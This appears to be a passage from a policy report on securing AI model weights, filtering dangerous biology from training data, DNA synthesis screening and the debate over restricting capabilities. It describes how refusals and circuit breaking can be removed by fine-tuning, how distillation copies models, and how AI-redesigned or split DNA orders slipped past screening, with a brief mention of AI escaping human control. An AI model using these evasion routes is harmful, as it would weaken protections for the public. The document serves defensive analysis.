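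RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
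| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scheme provides a useful common vocabulary, but a company that completes the SL4 list has not proved it can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

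### What companies claim

Companies commonly promise to protect model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments on weight security in 11 company policies and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine. But the promised protection was sometimes weak. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He adds that OpenAI's rules named no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both criticisms concern the companies' 2025 rules, which may have changed since.

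Outsiders have to estimate which security level companies meet because, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, companies do not state it publicly. The talk also says that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, which would fail SL2. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. If this is right, they have a reasonable defence against criminals and disgruntled employees but not against states. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. They used the model, which is much easier than taking its weights, but their success suggests that SL3's protection against insiders was incomplete.

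### Why nobody can add SL5 in a hurry

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Nevo, who worked on that report, later wrote that the United States would be years away from SL5 even if its national security depended on it. He proposed a government-led effort lasting two to three years and estimated that the secure data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars.

A task force with members from AI companies, government and the data-centre industry aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out its first draft requirements, which assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they finish the slow work beforehand.

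Much of that work involves buildings and hardware. The draft calls for buildings that block radio emissions, locked double-door entrances, and AI chips that protect the weights even when the computer around them is compromised. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and the security claims for commercial chips do not cover physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add such protections, so an AI company has to influence the design long before it buys the chips. Staff vetting is also slow, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can do it well enough without government help.

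One measure limits how fast data can leave the system, which slows theft because model weights are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second. If hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft takes about 231 days, yet the connection can still carry more than 15,000 words of text each second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful with few drawbacks, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their own limit might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

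SL5 also conflicts with selling access to a model, because customers reach models over the internet and an isolated network has no connection to it. RAND wanted more research into protecting models in commercial use, and the new draft focuses on models that companies use internally for AI research. Under current designs, a company may have to choose between SL5 and offering its most dangerous model to customers.

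OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, so even if the task force meets its target, SL5 will come about two years after the first model that may need it. Partial improvements are still worthwhile. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would leave only a few states able to steal a model, and a state has some reason to keep a stolen model from terrorists and rivals.

Securing a model's weights does not protect the knowledge of how to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research methods and notes that an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. But someone who learns a method still has to pay to train a model.

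### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy a model without taking its weights. In distillation, they send the model many questions, record its answers and train another model to imitate them. The copy has different weights and is probably weaker, but the copier has full control of it. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack, and its experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible this and other AI-specific attacks were.

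Guards and isolated storage cannot prevent distillation, because the copier uses the model as any customer does. The company has to limit how much each account can ask and detect when many accounts work together, so customer verification matters here too. If classifiers block detailed answers about weapons, the copier also cannot collect those answers as training examples. But the copier may still get a generally capable model and add the dangerous knowledge from elsewhere.

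### What a developer can do before publishing

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to protect an open model before releasing it. It can start by testing for dangerous abilities, which Chan and colleagues recommend measuring both before and after adversarial fine-tuning, because an attacker could modify the model in the same way. If the results are worrying, the developer can keep the weights private and offer supervised access, or share them only with vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a powerful model only with credible evidence that people can manage its risks.

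Licences add little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects anyway.

A developer can also try to ensure that the model never learns the dangerous material.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To avoid handling real weapons information, the researchers instead filtered out biology that is relevant to biological threats but fairly harmless by itself. They measured the models' knowledge of this biology with a public set of expert-written questions.

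The filter had two stages. The first used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents about the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier processed the rest and removed those it classified as too close to the unwanted subjects. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the main training text.

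A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without reading them. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but they caution that removing so much text could have effects that these tests miss.

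The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the unwanted kind of text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

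This result is impressive compared with earlier methods, but it is still a modest obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or roughly $100 assuming $3 per chip per hour. Anyone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good training text. The stand-in documents and their tests cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapons material might be harder to assemble. The need for such material would stop most novices, but a state laboratory already employs people who could write it.

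Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the matching summary, because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

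O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper could also read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for agents, which can find many papers, compare them and apply them to a particular problem. The ability to use retrieved information could also be useful in a model that the developer still controls. The developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing it.

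Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to describe a laboratory method but not to produce rude text. Their study has not settled whether filtering works in much larger models, which might infer some missing facts from the biology left in their training data.

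### Did filtering hold in biological models?

Developers of biological design tools have used the same approach, with weaker results. Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs but excluded viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model on 110 such viruses. It became modestly good at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. This is far from designing a dangerous virus, but it shows that a small amount of data can restore some of the excluded ability. Many viral genomes are public, so an attacker would not face the cost that might deter someone from retraining a language model.

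The developers of ESM3, a protein model, had removed sequences relevant to biosafety. Without retraining the model, testers who gave it parts of known hazardous proteins got it to reconstruct those proteins in a large fraction of attempts. Like the language models with a paper in the prompt, it could work from what the user supplied.

A newer method, weight locking, rearranges a model's weights so that ordinary fine-tuning works less well, without changing the model's initial behavior. Attackers who understood the method still recovered some of the restricted abilities. Chan and colleagues consider it a supplement to other protections, which seems right because anyone who downloads a locked model has unlimited time to study how it was locked.

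These protections are useful only if developers apply them. One survey found that 61.5% of the biological tools it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It found no relationship between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how freely available it was.

### The case for publishing weights

Publishing model weights lets outsiders study and change models they could not afford to train, which also helps safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could examine how filtering changes them internally, which is difficult through a company's chat interface. Independent researchers can also look for flaws that a developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss.

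Open weights also spread power more widely, because people can use them without a company's approval or an identity check. Users can keep sensitive work on their own machines. These advantages matter most to people in countries that AI companies distrust or do not serve.

The economic benefits of open-weight models are plausible but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run, and note that the software site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024. Neither figure measures what open-weight models contribute to the economy.

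Critics reply that most of these benefits do not require publishing the most dangerous models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Restricting the few models with serious biological or cyber abilities would leave most open development alone, and researchers could still study those few under supervision. Özcan and colleagues add that many "open" releases omit the training data and code, so outsiders cannot fully check or reproduce them anyway.

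This reply works well against the argument from research but less well against the argument about power, because somebody still has to decide which models are too dangerous and who may see them. An independent assessor would be a better judge than a competitor of the company seeking to publish. Withholding a model achieves little once an equally capable one is free to download, and open models usually catch up with closed ones within a year or two. The decision therefore matters most for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold.

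### Which protections survive

| Safeguard | If one group steals the weights | If anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, account checks, monitoring | Still cover ordinary customers, but not the thief | Anyone can avoid them |
| Refusals | The thief can train them away | Anyone can train them away |
| Filtered training data | Makes the missing knowledge harder to restore | The same, until somebody shares a retrained copy |
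| Checks by cloud companies | Work only if the thief rents machines | Work only on users who rent machines |
| Synthesis screening, disease surveillance, software repairs | Still work | Still work |

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only protection inside the model that is still hard to undo once the weights are stolen or published. Sharing weakens even this protection, because one skilled person can restore the missing knowledge and publish the altered weights, which novices can then download without repeating the work.

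For biology, this leaves the checks on materials and the ability to detect and contain an outbreak. Cyber attacks need no materials, and filtering training data would be harder because finding flaws takes many of the same skills as writing good software. A developer that publishes a model with strong hacking abilities relies almost entirely on the owners of computer systems to fix flaws before attackers find them.

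## How does DNA synthesis screening work, and what does it miss?

Once a model's weights are public, protection against biological misuse depends largely on checks outside the model, of which synthesis screening is the most developed. A chatbot can describe a virus and a design tool can output a sequence, but someone still has to obtain the physical DNA, which many laboratories buy online from specialist companies.

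*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Suppliers can now make much longer pieces of DNA, which customers join into genes or complete viral genomes. Anyone who wants a pathogen but has no sample will therefore probably need a supplier.

### What happens to an order

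The supplier's software first compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the usual method is to search a large database for the closest match to the order. If that match is a known sequence of concern, the software flags the order. This works well for known threats and their close variants, but it can clear a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them.

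DNA suppliers have not all screened orders for the same sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned in 2024 that companies were drawing up their lists of sequences independently, so a customer could try several companies in the hope that one would not flag the order.

The software checks an order one stretch at a time, and the rules set a minimum length for these stretches. The 2024 US framework originally set it at 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A US policy of November 2026 lowers it to 50. Three nucleotides encode one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so the minimum drops from about 66 amino acids to about 16. A lower minimum makes it harder to hide a dangerous gene by ordering it in pieces, but it can also cause more false alarms because short sequences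 are more likely to occur in harmless genes too.

False alarms are already common. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test of BLAST, the leading tool for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a sequence of concern. One reason is that dangerous organisms also have many harmless genes. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that came from a listed organism but posed no known risk.

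A person then has to review each flagged order. Gammack writes that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends checking everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including the end user, and keeping records of each transfer. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might order the same viral gene, and the software cannot distinguish between them. The supplier then has to rely on the customer check, which has the same weakness as it does at AI companies, because a person with valid credentials may still intend harm.

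Finally, the supplier fills the order or refuses it. A refused customer can go to another company, so much of the deterrent comes from reporting. Under the new US policy, screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve.

### Can AI disguise a dangerous protein?

Matching by similarity works only if a dangerous protein resembles one already listed. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could get around this kind of screening. The team used the tools to rewrite the amino-acid sequences of known harmful proteins while keeping their predicted shapes much the same. It then ran the redesigned sequences, which it called synthetic homologs, through four screening tools.

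*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that, for certain proteins, the AI-generated variants always got past at least one of the screening tools. After a patch, screening flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the companies wrote and released the fixes before the paper appeared.

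A remaining miss rate of 3% could matter because a design tool can produce thousands of variants. However, an attacker would need one that both passed screening and worked, and a computer prediction does not guarantee that a variant would work.

### Does cutting the design into pieces help?

A customer might also order a redesigned gene in short pieces and join them later. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) tested whether the patched tools would still catch such a gene. The researchers started with 5,505 proteins, mostly AI redesigns that probably kept their original shape, plus the natural proteins they were based on. They cut the DNA for each protein into overlapping pieces, using eight lengths from 25 to 200 nucleotides, which gave about 700,000 pieces. To measure false alarms, they did the same with another 1,036 harmless proteins.

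The researchers submitted all the pieces of one protein at one length as a single order. They counted the protein as caught if the tool flagged at least one piece. To score each tool, they used Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which penalises both missed threats and false alarms:

*MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]*

TP is the number of dangerous proteins the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless proteins it clears, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect tool scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. With this study's mix of proteins, a tool that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would score about 0.83. One that caught 80% and wrongly flagged 20% would score about 0.48.

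Without further changes, two of the four tools screened pieces as short as roughly 50 nucleotides about as well as whole genes. The third missed too many dangerous pieces, especially short ones, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better. The four tools still varied widely at 50 nucleotides, scoring from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's protection depends considerably on which one it uses.

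The result is reassuring, but the test was easier for the tools than a real attack. The researchers used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. They showed that cutting up a recognisable design does not hide it, but learned little about designs the tools had missed. They also gave each tool all the pieces together, whereas a real attacker might divide them among suppliers.

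Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or develop screening software, which gave the team access to working commercial tools but also makes independent tests valuable. Outsiders must apply to see the detailed data because the researchers consider it hazardous.

### Would the redesigned proteins work?

Neither study made the redesigned proteins or tested whether they would be harmful. Both used predicted structure as a guide to function, but a protein can have roughly the right shape and still not function.

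Wittmann and colleagues cite a separate laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Its results suggest that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make a protein that still works but differs enough to escape the patched software. Together with the test on pieces, these results make screening look stronger than the 2025 finding alone does.

But part of that strength comes from the limits of today's design tools. Detection fell as the pieces became less similar to the natural protein, which is unavoidable with this method. Wittmann and colleagues expect existing screening software to become ineffective if later tools can design working proteins with almost no resemblance to known ones, and nobody knows how long the patch will remain useful.

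### Suppliers that don't screen

Screening software can't stop dangerous orders at a company that doesn't use it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that, of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Many of these suppliers operate in low- and middle-income countries where governments have not yet considered the issue, which suggests that neglect is a bigger obstacle there than opposition.

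*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, and the industry meets both goals exactly, 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9) and 28% would not.

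An attacker who approached five suppliers at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one that would fill the order (1 − 0.72⁵). If the first supplier to catch the order also reported it and the police acted at once, the chance would fall to 28%. Both figures assume that the attacker can't tell the suppliers apart, which is why Sentinel Bio also wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that a bad actor can't easily identify a weak supplier. That goal conflicts to some extent with letting outsiders check who screens, although a regulator could test suppliers confidentially.

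### Divided orders and benchtop machines

A customer can also split an order among several suppliers so that none receives the whole design. Better matching helps if each piece is recognisable by itself. Otherwise, suppliers have to compare orders, which they are reluctant to do because orders can reveal customers' confidential research.

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer doesn't need to order it from a supplier. The November 2026 US policy requires new machines to block any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. It doesn't cover the many machines already in use. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, says the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't oblige them to.

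Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises a more basic objection in the same account. Researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and no check on orders will detect those changes.

### Screening for function and for whole orders

One way to address the weakness of similarity matching is to predict what a sequence does and flag it if the function is dangerous. For a long sequence, a computer can predict the folded shape and compare it with the shapes of known toxins. This doesn't work for a short piece alone. Wittmann and colleagues do not know whether anyone can predict a dangerous function from 50 nucleotides of the gene for a heavily redesigned protein. They expect suppliers would also need to consider the rest of the order, other orders and the customer. Function-based tools are in development, but as of July 2026 none was ready for routine use.

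Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have tried judging the order as a whole, which addresses a weakness of checking each piece separately. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that their algorithm, GED, estimates how difficult it would be to assemble the pieces of an order into a known toxin sequence. In the researchers' test set, it caught every disguised order and flagged no harmless ones. Perfect results on one test set seldom carry over to ordinary use, where orders are more varied, and the method still needs all the pieces to be part of a single order.

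Another proposal is for biological design tools to watermark their designs as they generate them. A tool often has several options that would work about equally well. A secret key could influence which ones it picks, leaving a statistical pattern that a supplier with the key could detect. SynthID Bio would apply this approach, following Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks for AI-generated images and text.

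A watermark could show a supplier which tool produced a design, and perhaps which company to ask about the user, but not whether the design is dangerous. A missing watermark would prove nothing, because an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add one, and a short piece of DNA may not have room for a readable one. So watermarking seems more useful for tracing designs from cooperative developers than for stopping a careful attacker.

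None of these methods fully resolves critics' objections to screening based on lists of dangerous organisms. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that people could in theory build many harmful constructs without any pathogen sequence. Function-based screening comes closest to addressing this problem, but someone would still have to decide which functions count as dangerous.

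### The American rules and their delay

DNA companies began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, and the US government published its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, meet the function-based standard that Ram criticised for lacking guidance, and detect short pieces that a customer could combine.

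President Trump interrupted this plan in May 2025 with an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* announced that a revision was coming but gave no date. Suppliers therefore had to prepare for an October 2026 deadline under rules the government had said it would change. The White House replaced the framework 23 days after the deadline.

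The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and which takes full effect in October 2027. Laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

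A violation can cost a laboratory its funding immediately and bar it from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress.

The policy's main weakness is that it covers only recipients of federal research money. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a would-be attacker need not be a professional researcher. A supplier that serves both federally funded and other customers might screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get.

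### What the Senate bill would add

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would extend mandatory screening to private customers. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026. It would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making them, to people in the United States.

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce one year after enactment to issue rules covering the following:

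- **Screening.** Suppliers would have to check orders against a government list and verify customers' identity and legitimacy.
- **Divided orders.** Suppliers would send information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system that could detect an order split among several companies while protecting customers' privacy.
- **Testing.** Auditors would check that suppliers were following the rules, partly by sending test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem and could then lose its approved status.
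- **Relief for ordinary research.** Suppliers could offer faster review to established institutions and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

The Secretary would have to update the rules at least every two years and set up a quick way to add new sequences to the list. A court could order a supplier to stop a violation and impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual or $750,000 on a company. A large supplier could afford that, but losing its approved status might hurt it more, because anyone who receives federal funds would then have to buy elsewhere.

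As introduced, the bill would require suppliers, including foreign ones, to screen orders from people in the United States, but it would not require American suppliers to screen orders from abroad. NTI wants Congress to cover those orders too, and wants NIST to test the screening software against AI-designed sequences.

By mid-November 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill or its House counterpart, H.R. 10197. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced. NTI recommends combining the two bills and passing the result early in the next Congress.

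### Rules in other countries

The UK, the European Union and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. These efforts matter to the United States too, because an attacker could order DNA from abroad and a pandemic would spread beyond the country where it began.

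*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread through trade. A foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to meet American requirements, and might then find it simpler to screen every order the same way. The paper recommends aligning the rules with International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards and building on NIST's tests of what screening tools can detect, so that suppliers could satisfy several governments with one system. This is plausible for large exporters, but a small company that sells only in its own country would have no such incentive.

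### What screening costs, and who wants it

Screening software need not cost much. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free, open-source tools: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. Much of the remaining cost is staff time. As a hypothetical example, if a supplier received 1,000 orders a day, its software flagged 5% of them, and an expert needed half an hour to review each flagged order, the reviews would take 25 hours of expert time a day. Flagging only 1% would reduce that to five hours, so more accurate software could save money even if the supplier had to pay for it.

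Screening also takes continuing money and work. The 2025 study showed that screening software can need a patch when design tools improve, and somebody has to pay for the updates and check that suppliers install them. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new US policy to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

Despite these costs, many suppliers agree with Gammack that the government should make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too. AI companies have their own reason to support screening, because it places part of the burden of preventing misuse on another industry, but they may still be right about its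 value.

Support from industry also raises the danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. A demanding certification process could shut out start-ups and favor large suppliers that already have compliance departments. AEI argues that uniform standards would prevent capture, and the free tools support its case. But a start-up would still have to pay for expert reviewers and audits, so the risk depends largely on how NIST and the Commerce Department write the detailed requirements.

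California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set requirements similar to the Senate bill's. Gammack welcomes California's effort but warns that suppliers would struggle to follow rules that differ by state and that customers could easily avoid them.

Esvelt and Gronvall both think screening is worthwhile but question how much it can achieve. Esvelt thinks the new policy will make misuse harder, but he worries about split orders and privately funded buyers. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic.

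### How long would a law take?

The two recent executive policies give a rough idea of how long screening rules take to come fully into force. The 2024 framework allowed about 29 months between its publication and its stricter second stage. Its replacement will also have taken about 29 months, from the executive order of May 2025 to full effect in October 2027. Neither needed a vote in Congress, and both applied only to federally funded research.

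Suppose Congress passes a version of S. 3741 in March 2027. In the faster case below, the Commerce Department meets its one-year deadline, and suppliers can comply at once because they already follow NIST's new standards. In the slower case, the rules come 15 months late, as the new policy did, and suppliers then get 11 months to comply, about as long as that policy allows.

| Stage | Faster case | Slower case |
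|---|---|---|
| Introduction to enactment | 14 months | 14 months |
| Writing the rules | 12 months | 27 months |
| Time for suppliers to comply | None | 11 months |
| Total from introduction | 26 months (March 2028) | 52 months (May 2030) |

The bill sets no separate deadline for suppliers to comply, so the last stage is especially uncertain. Congress might also take longer to pass the bill, or never pass it. Even in the faster case, mandatory screening for private customers would begin about three years after AI companies added their precautionary safeguards in 2025.

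Suppliers can start screening before the law requires it, because free tools already exist. Those that serve federally funded laboratories need NIST-verified screening by October 2027, and they could use the same system for their private customers from the first day. The law would still have to cover companies that choose not to do this.

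## Should society restrict dangerous capabilities or prepare for their spread?

Even in the faster case, a screening law would not cover private customers in the United States before 2028. Models that can help an attacker may be free to download well before then. Governments and companies can try to stop such models from spreading, or they can prepare for their spread. Most people who have written about this want some of both, but they disagree about which deserves most of the effort and how long a restriction can last.

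### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They think society should let a technology spread if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it mainly helps attackers and could cause catastrophic harm.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think biology clearly belongs in the second group, because a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. They also put power grids and water systems there, though they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. Operators of power and water systems often leave flaws unrepaired for years, either because they cannot interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software has closed.

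They propose three kinds of control:

- **Chips.** Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and inspect data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also report their location and shut down if somebody smuggled them.
- **Weights.** AI companies would protect model weights against terrorists and their own employees.
- **Public models.** Companies would use refusals, filters and customer verification to keep dangerous help from the wrong users.

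Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists, because publication would give the weights to terrorists as well as states. They worry less about theft by a superpower's spies, which their plan does not try to prevent because they consider prevention implausible. They argue that rivals could agree to the ban out of self-interest, just as self-interest led the United States to help Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed.

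### Toner's case for using the time

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody will attempt one. But she thinks a restriction meant to last indefinitely would fail, because the cost of reproducing any given level of capability keeps falling.

To control the most advanced models, a government can watch the few companies able to afford them. The ability to help a novice make smallpox is harder to control because more people can afford it every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how fast costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

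Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only need to watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She therefore values restriction for the adaptation buffer it provides before a capability becomes widely available. Society can lengthen its preparation time by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it sooner:

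*time to prepare = warning before the capability appears + time until it spreads*

If open models trail closed ones by six months, forecasting a dangerous capability a year before it first appears gives society 18 months to prepare for its spread instead of 6. This is partly why companies' tests of biological uplift are useful.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive together, or someone could find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

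### The case for resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made models cheap to train could defeat it. Hendrycks and his co-authors do propose several controls, but publishing one sufficiently capable model would bypass nearly all of them. Defences spread across hospitals, power companies and laboratories would not all fail at once in this way.

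Kapoor and Narayanan also object that to keep a capability from spreading for long, a government would have to control which models people may publish and perhaps which research they may share. These rules would burden companies and ordinary users who had harmed nobody. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

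Those who favour preparing for spread mainly cite tools that find software flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they became a standard part of defence. This is good evidence that defenders can adapt to a powerful tool. The comparison is limited, though, because turning a flaw into a working attack still took rare skill, and AI agents now do much of that work too.

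Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful and that teenagers could once bring down leading shopping sites. They also call the US government's record on building resilience underwhelming. Building resilience requires money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can issue an order to a few AI companies. This is a serious weakness in their case, because it depends on governments actually building the defences. Their answer is to fix ordinary policymaking, which could take longer than the buffer lasts.

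The three positions are closer than they sound. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run. All three sides also support DNA synthesis screening, although Hendrycks and his co-authors cite it as a model for nonproliferation, Toner as a way to use the buffer, and Kapoor and Narayanan as a form of resilience.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort the measures more usefully, separating changes to AI itself, such as refusals and limits on release, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Adaptation can make harmful use harder or less attractive (avoidance), stop an attempt from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage if it succeeds (remedy).

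The cyber examples below are theirs. The biological ones apply the same scheme to measures that Toner suggests.

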